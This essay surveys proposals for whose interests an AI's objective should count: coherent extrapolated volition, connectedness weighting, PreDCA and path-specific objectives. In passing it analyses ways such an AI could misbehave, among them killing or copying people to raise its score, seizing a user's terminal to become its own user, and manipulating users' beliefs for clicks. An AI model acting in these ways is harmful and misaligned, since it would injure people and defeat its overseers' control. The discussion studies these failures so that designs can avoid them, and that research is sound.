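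If people survive fission, the division of one mind into several, then an AI that counts only existing people might have as much reason to fill the universe with minds as one that counts everybody, provided the new minds came from dividing present ones, as Carl Shulman noted about necessitarianism. If fission is death, the restriction still works much as its designers intended. The same list of names could therefore produce a cautious AI or a very expansionist one, depending on the unresolved question of whether people survive fission.

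### Weighting people by connectedness

Another approach is to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a copy is on the list with a matter of degree. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes weighting each being's wellbeing by how much of a given identity it carries:

S = Σ cᵢ × wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the wellbeing of being i, and cᵢ is its connectedness, a number between 0 and 1. Hendrycks treats an identity as a pattern of information, such as memories, skills and values. In the simplest version, beings that carry the same piece of the pattern share the credit for it equally. He developed the formula to describe what an AI or a person has reason to care about, but a designer could apply it to each person on a list.

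Under the formula, a thousand identical copies of one person still count as one person, because each has a connectedness of 1/1,000. Deleting 999 of them loses very little, which Hendrycks compares to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. As the copies live separate lives and form their own memories, each develops an identity that would be lost if it were deleted.

The wellbeing of the copies still matters, which recreates the problem with Pavel. Suppose his wellbeing is 30, and the AI makes a copy with the same memories, skills and values but a wellbeing of 90. Each now has half the connectedness, so the score for Pavel's identity rises from 30 to 60. If the AI then kills the original, the score rises to 90. If the AI fixed Pavel's identity when the list was made, memories he formed later would not protect him, because they would not be part of the pattern. An AI that kept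 updating his identity would have to decide which of the two Pavels to follow.

Hendrycks also applies the formula to a whole community. Suppose a thousand people, each with a wellbeing of 90, carry all of their community's pattern, and an AI adds a million strangers, each with a wellbeing of 1, who share only a general fifth of it, such as its language and common knowledge. Total wellbeing rises from 90,000 to 1,090,000, but the community's score falls from 90 to about 72 because nearly all the weight for that fifth goes to the strangers.

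If the strangers had a wellbeing of 100, the score would instead rise to about 92, and adding more of them would hardly raise it further. The formula therefore limits the incentive to create happy people but doesn't remove it. The limit also depends on how much the newcomers share with the community. An AI could raise the limit by giving them detailed memories of the community's history and members.

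Hendrycks does not claim that this measure of connectedness is the best one. Under it, people who carry rare parts of the community's pattern would count for more than people whose knowledge and habits many others share. For example, the last speaker of a language would count for more than a neighbour who speaks only the common language, even if their lives went equally well.

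## Basing the objective on the wishes of people now living

Hibbard's agent judges every future by the standards people had when it started, including their mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) also starts from living people, but it proposes that a superintelligent AI work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had matured together for longer. The AI would then act on the wishes that people would share.

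Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B. For harder questions, the AI would model Fred's mind and predict how his wishes would change as he learned facts, considered arguments and overcame motives he disapproves of in himself. It would do this for everyone in the extrapolation base, the people whose idealised wishes set its goal, and model how they would influence one another.

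The AI would give more weight to strong, settled wishes. Yudkowsky suggests that 10% of people with a strong, clear preference might outweigh 60% with a weak, confused one. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down safely. Some researchers expect little agreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on using AI to help people flourish, treats Yudkowsky's idea as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

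Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure, which could rewrite or replace itself if people's idealised wishes favoured something else. It would begin with the wishes of humanity "as they exist today", and a majority could later vote to include chimpanzees. He rejected a procedure that granted each individual's idealised wishes separately, because the programmers would have to define an "individual" correctly at the first attempt. Under a collective procedure, people could vote to switch to an individual one, but they would then have no way to switch back.

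An AI whose objective is based on the wishes of living people gives future people as much weight as the living would want on reflection. Yudkowsky expected trillions of future lives or more, and hoped that later generations would rethink the choices of the present one. He also warned against giving the past a veto, since Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of America in 2000. The procedure is supposed to avoid this by predicting moral growth. If it did so perfectly, it might reach much the same conclusions whether it started from the wishes of people in 1800 or of people alive today. The less it changes people's wishes, the more the result depends on whose wishes it starts from.

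### Why start with the living?

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* argues in detail for a base made up of all existing humans. Arbital was a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Yudkowsky and others edited the article, which was last updated on August 19, 2023. The article recommends against trying coherent extrapolated volition with the first very powerful AI, because it would be too hard to get right. A project might instead promise to use it for a second AI, once a more limited one had dealt with the immediate danger.

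People must be able to accept the promise before they know what the AI will do. Suppose two scientists disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would want an AI with the other's figure built in, but both might accept an AI that learned the answer from evidence. Similarly, Alice is unlikely to persuade Carol that an AI should follow Alice's idealised wishes instead of Bob's. Counting everyone's wishes is an obvious compromise. Game theorists call such an option a Schelling point, a choice people settle on because each expects the others to do the same.

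In 2004 Yudkowsky made a similar argument about enemies. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers wondering how to advise an American atheist who was building a superintelligence. They could not expect the American to count only Muslims' wishes, so they would recommend counting everyone's. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice. If every project followed it, people would have less reason to fight over who built the AI.

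Limiting the objective to the wishes of living people has a practical advantage, because only they can help to build the AI, allow others to build it, or try to stop them.

### Animals, the dead and people without power

Arbital's article gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the base:

- People might be wrong to think that animals matter morally. If animals do matter, people's idealised wishes would protect them anyway, whereas a vote for animals might be impossible to withdraw.
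- Animals' idealised wishes might be very strange. They might outvote humans and choose to become "God-Emperors" ruling over other, suffering animals.
- Some people may not care about animals even on reflection. Those who do care can use their own share of influence to protect them, and it would be unfair to give them extra influence in advance.

The article admits that the first two reasons would also justify counting only the people who worked on the AI, because those people might be wrong to count everyone else, and everyone else's idealised wishes might contain something horrible. So the case depends on the third reason and on the fact that animals do not sponsor AI projects, permit them or get angry about being left out.

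Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, rejects this boundary and would include every sentient being. Moret compares the standard base to one made up only of men, or only of the AI developer's chief executive. Those people might care about everyone else on reflection, but few of us would want to rely on that. Relying on humans to protect animals may be even riskier, given how humans treat animals on factory farms. Moret also thinks uncertainty about whether a being matters is a reason to include it, since leaving it out might harm it.

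Both sides have a point about uncertainty, because it could be hard to correct the mistake of either including animals or excluding them. Once included, animals may vote to stay, and if they are excluded, they have no vote with which to object. The article's proposal lets people admit animals later, but only if enough of those already in the base would want to.

The dead are a harder case, because some of them did contribute, such as I. J. Good, who wrote about machines that could design better machines. Their wishes would also be less alien than those of animals. According to the article, though, living people can vote to include the physicist Leo Szilard if that would be kind or fair, and Szilard will not "rise from the grave and rebuke us" if they leave him out.

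The article includes infants and uncontacted tribes, although they cannot rebuke anyone either. It also includes any frozen people whom doctors could revive. It gives four reasons: ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, these people will be present in the future, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

Except for the simplicity of the boundary, these reasons apply equally well to a child born the day after the count. That child will also live in the future the AI shapes, and the parents may well be offended by the child's exclusion. The article has separate answers on mammals, other intelligent species, the dead and the powerless, but none on people not yet born.

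Including infants in the base may also help them less than it appears to. Yudkowsky pointed out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human. If the AI idealised an infant's wishes separately, it might produce a very strange mind that had never grown up in the usual sense. In a collective procedure, adults' wishes can ensure that infants grow up first.

### How much a minority can protect

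Anyone outside the base depends on the wishes of those inside it. Arbital's article argues, optimistically, that few people in a world with superintelligence would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected could prevent it. This argument is based on something like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for different views bargain and can concentrate their influence on what matters most to them.

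The same power could let a small group do great harm. In a note from 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg about what happens if the delegates fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate then has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. Let a good future be worth 1 to the other 99%, an empty one 0 and hell −100. If bargaining fails, they can expect

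0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to let the 1% use all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out random dictatorship as the starting point for bargaining. The example also shows why including even a tiny group in the base could matter a lot, depending on how the AI combines wishes.

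*Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should be aligned to, objects that coherent extrapolated volition relies on wishes alone. If the AI concluded that idealised people would approve of some well-meant deception, it would deceive. *Position* would instead have the AI follow some rules, including honesty, whatever people's idealised wishes were. Such rules could protect people outside the base without counting their wishes, but somebody would have to choose the rules. Yudkowsky refused to build in a bill of rights for this reason, although he accepted that a selfish majority might then disenfranchise everyone else.

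### Other ways to divide influence

A commenter on Arbital's article disputes that equal votes for the living are an obvious compromise, and imagines five people who each have a different rule. An invented world shows how much the choice could matter. It has ten living humans, one of whom holds half the power and wealth, along with 40 dead humans, 50 humans who would be born later and 100 living animals.

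| Proposed rule | Share of the ten living humans | Share of the most powerful one |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: equal weight for each living person | 100% | 10% |
| Bob: equal weight for every living creature whose wishes the AI can idealise | 9% | 0.9% |
| Carol, who is rich: weight by present influence | 100% | 50% |
| Dennis: equal weight for everyone who has ever lived | 20% | 2% |
| Evelyn, who has many children: weight for future generations too | 17% | 1.7% |

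The commenter thinks people could argue for alternatives to any of these rules, since none is clearly the most natural. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the obvious approach might be to give each person just enough influence that they gain nothing by fighting. Equal votes would instead take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, who are the people best able to take over the project or stop it.

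The commenter adds that a new dictator of the world who wanted to be fair could either divide everything equally or leave property where it is, and people could reasonably object to both. An AI might easily give everyone a comfortable life, but many people also have wishes about the world as a whole, and these can conflict however rich the world becomes. Someone replying to the comment points to newly added sections of the article, including the one on whom to count, but doubts that they will satisfy the commenter.

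The comment makes a strong case that actual negotiations would produce unequal weights, because governments and AI companies would take part and most of the world's population would not. Still, people already know equal voting from elections, and outsiders could check whether an AI's instructions followed that rule more easily than they could check a complicated formula. These advantages support equal weights more than they support counting only people now living. A rule that counted everyone who has ever lived would be just as easy to state, although the AI would know almost nothing about most of those people.

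### Changing who is alive before the count

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger accepts Yudkowsky's principle that people should have no motive to fight over the starting procedure, but thinks basing the objective on the wishes of living people violates it. Someone who wanted to influence the result could try to extend the lives of people whose values they liked and let others die.

Suppose that, after idealisation, 52 people out of 100 would favour one future and 48 another, with equally strong wishes. If five of the 52 died before the count, the second future would win by 48 to 47. If the 48 instead had five more children, whose idealised wishes matched their parents', it would win by 53 to 52.

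Basing an AI's objective on the wishes of people now living might make killing a better way to influence the AI than lying. Yudkowsky's procedure corrects false beliefs, so it should undo much of what a dishonest campaign achieves, but it cannot undo a death, because the AI does not consult the dead. The main protection is that nobody knows exactly what other people would want if they knew more, so a would-be killer could easily eliminate the wrong people.

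Hubinger also objects that chance determines who is alive. At the birth and death rates given earlier, choosing the group one day later would add about 360,000 people and remove about 170,000. It is hard to see why someone who died on Monday should have no say when someone born on Tuesday does. Hubinger extends the point to people in "nearby Everett branches", parallel histories that exist if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. Hubinger worries more broadly that people now living may tyrannise the future by adopting policies deeply unjust to later people, or to people who might have existed.

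One reply to Hubinger is that war and murder already allow people to change who is alive, and that bad people already have reasons to use them. This is true, but control over a superintelligence's goal could be worth far more than control over a country, so the added incentive might be large. Another part of the same reply is that living people's wishes about the past and the future would be enough to prevent radical injustice. A second reply is that some tyranny of the present is acceptable, to the extent that living people would endorse it on reflection, and that they would probably want to leave their descendants room to change. Under either reply, future people have no protection if living people do not care about them.

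### Choosing a date

The reply about war and murder also suggests basing the calculation on everyone alive at a particular timestamp in UTC, the world's standard time. One reason is that the calculation might otherwise never finish, because people are continually being born, growing up and dying. There are about four births and two deaths a second, so an answer one second old would already be about six changes out of date. These changes might not matter if almost everyone agreed, but if two groups were evenly balanced, the result could keep switching between them unless a timestamp fixed who was counted.

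Whether a timestamp would also stop people from manipulating the base depends on when the chosen moment falls and when people learn of it.

| Moment of the count | What people could gain by changing who is alive | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two years after the announcement | Extra votes from births, and fewer opposing votes from deaths, during those two years | Everyone born after the count |
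| The moment of the announcement | Nothing afterwards, but anyone who expected the announcement could have acted earlier | Everyone born after the announcement |
| Five years before the announcement | Nothing, if people who have died since then keep their votes | Everyone born in the past five years or later |

A date announced two years ahead gives people an incentive to have children whose wishes will count. With only six months' notice, children conceived after the announcement would be born too late, but people would still have an incentive to keep dying allies on life support or kill their opponents.

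Even a surprise announcement might not be enough. If people expected a superintelligence to consult whoever was alive, they could start trying to change the population before anyone chose a date. As long as nobody foresaw that designers would choose it, a past date such as noon on January 1, 2020 avoids this, because no one can now change who was alive then.

A past date works only if people who die after it remain in the base. At current rates, a date five years ago would include about 300 million people who have since died. The AI would have to predict their idealised wishes without examining their brains or talking to them. If it gave less weight to people it knew less about, killing someone and destroying their records would still reduce their influence, because fixing the date does not protect the evidence about the people included.

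The same date would leave out roughly 640 million young children. Their parents are in the base and would probably want the AI to look after them, but the exclusion becomes harder to defend as the children grow up. On the earlier population estimates, a base fixed in 2026 would leave out about 2.5 billion of the 9.5 billion people alive in 2046. Some of them would already be adults, who could protest, vote against the project or sabotage it. The practical argument for counting living people was that they could do these things, so the same argument counts against keeping a base that leaves these adults out.

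An old date would also shift influence from countries with many young people to those with older populations. A past date stops people from gaining influence by changing the population, but if the date were still open to negotiation, each group would have reason to push for the one at which its share was largest.

### A base that grows

Moret proposes that, at each moment, the AI do what all the sentient beings then alive would want on reflection. After each action, the AI adds any new beings to the base, without needing the existing members' permission, and works out the whole group's shared wishes again.

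Moret warns against a simpler version, in which the AI tries to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts, because that would again give the AI an incentive to create minds that are easy to please. In Moret's version, those whose wishes already count decide which new beings to create. Moret expects them not to create minds that would take over, because they would know that each newcomer will get a vote.

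That knowledge could also lead them to prevent births they would otherwise have welcomed. Suppose 52 members favour one policy, 48 favour another, and ten children are expected who would all side with the 48. Once born, the children would reverse the result, to 58 against 52. The 52 therefore have a reason to stop the AI from updating its base, or to want it to prevent the births. This is the conflict between Ada and Ben again, except that the older members want to protect their control instead of their resources. Reflection might make them more generous, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

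### Deciding who belongs before asking what they want

Hubinger's own solution has two rounds. In the first, the AI uses the idealised wishes of living people only to decide which beings should count as human for this purpose. In the second, it takes its goal from the shared wishes of that whole class, which could include people who are dead, not yet born or merely possible.

Suppose the 52 and the 48 would both choose the same class of 1,000 people in the first round, and 600 of the 1,000 would side with the 52. Killing five of the 52 would not change the result, because the first round would still choose the same class, the victims would still belong to it, and their side would still win by 600 to 400.

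The result is different if the two groups disagree about whom to include. Suppose the 52 want the class of 1,000, but the 48 want to count only living people. After five of the 52 have died, the 48 win the first round by one vote. They also win the second, because only the same 95 people are consulted. Two rounds therefore remove the incentive to kill only if people with different wishes would still agree about whom to include.

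Hubinger acknowledges that ordinary coherent extrapolated volition might reach the same arrangement if people would want it on reflection, but sees a benefit in fixing it beforehand. One respondent argues that this could make conflict more likely, because a powerful group that disliked the fixed procedure would have a reason to seize control and change it before the AI started. The respondent would rather begin with roughly everyone alive at some future moment and let their idealised wishes enlarge or shrink the group.

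Another difficulty is how much weight to give merely possible people. There are far more possible human minds than actual ones, and many would be very unlike anyone who has ever lived. If each had an equal vote, they could easily outvote everyone on Earth. Voters in the first round would have to choose weights as well as members, and a small change in the weights might affect the result more than killing people would, which the two rounds were meant to make pointless. The first round also needs its own list of living people, so the designer still has to choose a date for it.

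## Testing whether a person's existence depends on the AI

PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a protocol by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, uses a causal test instead of a chosen date. Its AI serves the humans who could have stopped it from running. Kosoy calls any agent that could have done so a precursor.

The AI starts with many hypotheses about what the universe is like. For each one, it takes four steps:

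1. It finds all the precursors.
2. It discards the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly neither a human, an animal nor an earlier AI.
3. It decides which of the remaining precursors are human.
4. It combines those humans' goals into one objective.

The AI then merges the results from the surviving hypotheses. It can put the objectives on a common scale and combine them, or choose what to do by a vote that gives more weight to more probable hypotheses.

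The second step guards against the AI serving the goals of aliens that it mistakenly believes are simulating its surroundings. The AI might come to believe this because a hypothesis that includes such aliens may be simpler than one that describes our world directly. The aliens would then count as precursors, because they could have chosen not to run the simulation.

### Finding agents and their goals

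PreDCA is based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The theory treats agents as programs. To find out whether a program is running, the AI checks whether the world would look different if the program had given a different output.

A program counts as an agent if it pursues some fairly simple goal well. Suppose Rosa waters a garden, and only one in 2⁵⁰ randomly chosen ways of behaving would keep it as healthy. The goal "keep the garden healthy" then scores 50 points. The AI subtracts the length of the goal's description, say 20 bits, which leaves 30. This subtraction is meant to rule out contrived goals such as "do exactly what Rosa does", which fit perfectly but take a long time to describe.

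One critic pointed out that the subtraction may not be enough. Suppose Rosa makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and a 200-bit program describes how she makes them. If all sequences of choices are equally likely, only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matches hers, so the contrived goal scores 1,000 − 200 = 800, far more than the garden. A measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) avoids this by replacing the first number with the length of the shortest program that would do as well. The contrived goal then scores about 200 − 200 = 0. A reader objected that this measure could give very capable agents low scores, because a powerful general method of pursuing goals may be a short program. Kosoy agreed that the measure is only a toy model and that a realistic one would have to account for computing time.

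### The precursor test

Let G be the AI, H another agent and Θ a hypothesis about the universe. A policy is a complete rule for how an agent responds to whatever it observes. Write R(Θ | H follows σ) for the set of programs that run if Θ is true except that H follows policy σ. Then:

H is a precursor of G under Θ if, for some policy σ, G is not in R(Θ | H follows σ)

H is a precursor if H could have done something that would have kept the AI's program from ever running. H need not have wanted to do this or known that it was possible. An engineer who could have refused to start the AI is a precursor, and so is a shopkeeper who could have burned down the data centre.

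The definition has a gap in what should be the clearest case. If a hypothesis includes the fact that Priya started the AI, supposing that she refused contradicts the hypothesis, so the AI has nothing to evaluate. Priya would then fail the test because the AI was too sure of what she did. Kosoy suggests also applying the test to vaguer versions of each hypothesis, such as one in which Priya was at the keyboard and the AI ran only if she started it.

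An agent whose existence depends on the AI's policy can never pass the test, because the AI assumes nothing about its own policy when it works out which programs are running. If Tomas's birth requires the AI to keep a fertility clinic open, the hypothesis does not determine whether his program runs, so the AI never evaluates what he could have prevented. The same applies to any mind the AI might build, so it cannot change its objective by creating beings who are easy to please.

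Killing people does not change the result either. Rosa's program was running before the AI started, and her later death cannot change that. If the AI brainwashes her, only the earlier Rosa is a precursor, and the AI still follows the earlier Rosa's goals. But the test only removes the motive to kill people in order to change the objective. If the precursors' combined goals favoured a plan in which Rosa died, the AI would carry it out.

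### Who passes

PreDCA and necessitarianism, which counts only people who exist under every option, both exclude people whose existence depends on the AI, but they select different groups.

| Person | Necessitarianism | Precursor test |
|---|---|---|
| Adult alive at start-up | Counts | Almost certainly passes |
| Ancestor who died in 1900 | Counts, though little can now affect their welfare | Passes, and their goals carry weight |
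| Baby born an hour before start-up | Counts | Probably fails |
| Child conceived a year after start-up | Counts only if born under every option | Fails |

The baby fails the test because nothing a newborn does in an hour is likely to stop the AI. Crying might make an engineer late for work, but passing the test requires preventing the AI's program from ever running. So on a strict reading, the test excludes people who are alive at start-up and will live with the AI longer than anyone else. A designer could add them by hand, but would then have to choose a date again.

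Ancestors easily pass the test. If a farmer in 1700 had moved to another village, that would have changed who was born afterwards, including the people who built the AI. Kosoy notes that the test could include every human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids. Including the dead matters more in PreDCA than under a necessitarian rule that measures welfare, because PreDCA follows people's goals, and a dead farmer's goals could concern how people live today. If the AI gave all precursors equal weight, the goals of the dead would together outweigh those of the living.

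### Narrowing the group to the user

Kosoy's remedy is to serve only the nearest precursor, whom she calls the user. Suppose the AI displays one of eight symbols at random. The person at the screen sees it and types a reply, which reaches the AI two seconds later. A colleague in another city might hear about the symbol by email and affect what the AI observes five minutes later. The AI picks the precursor who first completes this loop from the AI to the person and back. The farmer never completes it, because nothing the AI does can affect someone who has died.

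The AI measures each link by how much information passes along it. A person receives three bits if they can tell all eight symbols apart, and none if they see only that the screen is on. The return link is harder to measure because a camera cannot record every nerve signal in the user's brain. Kosoy would therefore set a time limit so short that only the user should qualify, and have the AI choose the agent with the strongest link. The user must still be a precursor, or the AI could build a new agent, put it in front of the screen and serve that agent instead.

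By 2023 the protocol was called Physicalist Superimitation, and Kosoy described it for a single user. The AI discards any hypothesis in which it finds no user or more than one, works out the user's goals, and chooses the policy that best serves those goals across the remaining hypotheses. It considers only the user's life before the AI began to influence the user, so it gains nothing by changing them. Because it treats the user as a program, it can also work out how the user as they were then would have responded to new situations.

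Kosoy leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader, and speculates that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation. Until someone works out that extension, the precise version of the protocol counts only one person. Everyone else, living or not yet born, depends on that person's concern for them. This gives up the advantage Yudkowsky saw in counting everybody, because people would have good reason to fight over who that one person is.

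### Weaknesses and criticism

Kosoy listed three main concerns about PreDCA. The definition of a precursor might have serious conceptual flaws. The AI also needs a good way to tell humans from hostile agents, which requires knowledge from outside computer science, and she had no concrete plan for obtaining it. Once the AI was confident that it had identified its precursors, it would defer to its users only as far as their inferred goals required. If it had identified the wrong people, its users might be unable to correct it.

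The post *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that specifying a particular human with mathematical precision is close to impossible. If a designer defines the user as whoever controls a certain terminal, the AI could seize the terminal and become its own user. The precursor test blocks that move, because the AI could not have prevented itself from running before it existed. It is harder to answer the post's broader objection that humans do not exactly fit any mathematical object of a reasonable size, including a rational agent with a utility function.

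Kosoy replies that useful models are often approximate. Astronomers routinely use the Sun's centre of mass, even though it has no exact location because nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the Sun. But astronomers can check that the error is small, while a powerful AI would push the world towards whatever its model of a person scored highest, where the model might be least accurate.

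Another critic worried that somebody could mislead the AI, which has to reconstruct the user's past, by destroying records or planting false ones. A defender answered that physical events leave so many traces that a capable AI would discover what happened. The critic doubted that enough traces would survive if someone blew up a great deal at once. Although later events cannot change who passes the precursor test, they can still change what the AI believes about those people.

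### What became of the protocol

The monotonicity principle in the theory behind PreDCA prevents an agent from placing negative value on running a computation, so an AI based on it would ignore a user's wish that a suffering mind never run. In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy called the conflict between this principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, though she still considered PreDCA the most promising approach to alignment she knew. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) continued the work. Edits to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* report a "seemingly satisfactory solution" and rename PreDCA Computational Superimitation (COSI).

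COSI is still an informal proposal. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's funding request for her research group CORAL, describes the protocol as one candidate approach and emphasizes basic theory, such as how learning systems exploit regularities in the world. Her recent posts also concern learning theory. *The hard core of alignment* says that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and expresses the hope that CORAL will not decide alone that they are right. Kosoy responded that she hopes to build a superintelligence based on COSI or a descendant of it, but only after much more theory and tests on small models, and only if other projects were about to build an unsafe one and refused to pause. She added that CORAL would support a global moratorium that included CORAL.

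### Counting the people of a do-nothing world

PreDCA's precursor test counts people who existed before the AI. A designer could instead have the AI predict who would exist if it did nothing, and count those people. This baseline group would include future generations, which the precursor test excludes.

The closest formal work concerns other things that an AI should not manipulate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider parts of the world that are hard to write a good objective for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. They call these parts delicate. Their AI scores an action a as follows:

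Score(a) = U(a, Z(d))

Here d is a default action, Z(d) is the state the delicate parts would be in after the default, and U is the AI's ordinary objective. The AI scores each action by counting its usual effects on everything else, but as if the delicate parts had followed their default course.

Suppose a news app can show a balanced feed or an angry one. The balanced feed gets 60 clicks. The angry feed would get 40 if the user's beliefs stayed the same, but 90 once it had made the user angrier. An AI that simply maximises clicks shows the angry feed. The path-specific AI shows the balanced feed, because it scores the angry one at 40, as if the user's beliefs had not changed. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an AI has no incentive to control the delicate parts of its environment, such as the user's beliefs here, because no chain of cause and effect in its calculation runs from its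 action through them to its score.

The AI can still change people's beliefs by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate parts are stable, meaning that accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare these parts to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling.

What a person would want if the AI did nothing is not always a good standard for judging the AI. In the conspiracy example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob returns to his natural state whenever the AI does nothing, and it seems right to judge the AI by what he wants in that state. But they point out that a story with the same mathematical structure can make the AI's influence look desirable. If Bob's natural state were a delusion and the AI were helping him out of it, few people would want to judge the AI by what the deluded Bob wants. Carroll and colleagues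 call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by all the standards a person could come to have. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tries to separate changes worth following from the rest, which takes more than knowing what would have happened anyway.

### From beliefs to populations

Farquhar and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues wrote about the state of people who already exist. Extending these ideas to who gets born would mean treating the population itself as delicate, so that the AI scored each option as if the population were the one that would exist if the AI did nothing.

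This restriction would remove an incentive that the remedies for presentism left in place. In the case of Ada and Ben, Ben would remain in the calculation and still use his share, so the AI would gain nothing by preventing his birth. It would also gain nothing by creating people who are easy to satisfy.

Almost anything the AI does changes the timing of conceptions, so most people who would be born in the baseline world, where the AI does nothing, will never be born in the actual one. Suppose Ira is alive now. If the AI does nothing, Noor will be born. If it carries out plan A or plan B, Omar will be born instead.

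| Option | Ira | Noor | Omar | Ira and Noor, scoring zero if absent | Ira alone | Ira, with Noor imagined in Omar's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 6 | – | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Plan A | 7 | – | 2 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Plan B | 6 | – | 9 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

If people who are never born score zero, the AI does nothing, because any plan would prevent Noor's birth. In practice, even a trivial output might prevent it. If it does, Noor scores zero whatever the AI does next, so only Ira affects the choice. The AI then prefers plan A to plan B, and Omar gets 2 instead of 9. The rule ends up counting hardly anyone except people alive at the start, although it seemed to include future generations.

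A path-specific AI would instead imagine Noor living under each plan. If she would fare as Omar does, it would choose plan B, which is much better for Omar. But Omar benefits only because he resembles someone who does not exist. On the earlier population estimates, if the AI started in 2026 and soon changed nearly every conception, around four in five people in the baseline world of 2096 would be imaginary, like Noor.

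The substitution might do little harm when the imaginary and actual populations are similar, since good schools and clean water would help both. It fails when the AI's own actions make the two populations different. Suppose a city would have a million inhabitants in the baseline world, but the AI builds a railway that raises the population to two million. The AI would plan the water supply for one million, and the shortage would not lower its score. The assumption of stability does not hold here, because an accidental change in the population has done serious harm.

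The AI also cannot learn the answer by experiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot in general identify the quantities in their objective, except for effects one step ahead. The AI must rely on its own model of a world that never happens, and its designers could not check how Noor would have fared in that world.

The test would also require deciding what doing nothing means. If it means stopping suddenly, an AI that runs a power grid would cause a blackout, and the baseline population would be the survivors and their children. Farquhar and colleagues' definition replaces only the present action with a default, and has the AI assume that it will afterwards behave as it currently expects to. That avoids the blackout if the default is to keep the grid running. But if the AI expects to close a fertility clinic next year whatever it does today, the children who would have been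 conceived there after the closure are missing from the baseline, so they don't count in today's decision.

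## Risk, extinction and long lives when only existing people count

If an AI counts only the welfare of people who already exist, human extinction lowers its score only by what those people lose. There are 8.3 billion of them with about 40 years left on average, so the loss is about 332 billion years of life, however many people would have been born later. If everyone instead became infertile and lived out a long and happy life, humanity would die out in about a century, but the AI would count no loss except any sadness the living felt about it.

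Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that the universe could support so many future lives that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years in settling it if that reduced the risk of losing those lives by one percentage point. He argues that a utilitarian with a person-affecting view would leave them out, since their existence depends on present choices. For that utilitarian, extinction would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, and preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else.

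Bostrom also saw that speed would matter to a person-affecting utilitarian, because new technology might greatly extend the lives of people now alive, but only if it arrived before they died. Such a utilitarian would therefore have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age while waiting for safety.

### The break-even risk

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) quantified this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper is about when humans should launch a superintelligent AI. Applying it to an AI's own objective is an inference, but an AI that counted only existing people would face the same kind of choice, such as whether to try a dangerous technology or build a more powerful successor.

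In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average if nobody ever launches superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

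Launching raises life expectancy whenever the risk x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. Even if success added only 20 years, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%.

The limit also depends on how long people could live without the gamble. If an AI could safely give everyone 200 years, the break-even risk would fall to 86%. If it could safely give them 1,000 years, the risk would fall to 29%. Some critics say the paper gives too little attention to other ways of extending life, including cryonics, which means freezing people in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify waiting longer.

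### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

A footnote in the paper allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. One critic used this reading to build an equivalent deal in which 3% of people gain 1,400 years of life and the other 97% die now.

| Option | What happens | Average years per person |
|---|---|---|
| No launch | Everyone lives about 40 more years | 40 |
| Gamble | 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years, otherwise all die | 42 |
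| Deal | 3% live 1,400 years and 97% die | 42 |

An AI that maximised the expected number of years lived by existing people would choose the deal over no launch. The 249 million survivors would live a total of about 349 billion years, slightly more than the 332 billion that all existing people would live without a launch.

The critic thinks most people would find the deal horrible, and argues that the gamble is worse. The survivors of the deal could have descendants, while the gamble has a 97% chance of ending humanity. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should therefore prefer the deal. This means the gamble is unacceptable if the deal is.

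Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only which risks would raise life expectancy, not which are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These distinctions are reasonable, but an AI that only adds up years would not make them. A designer would have to build them into its objective.

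### Discounting and diminishing value

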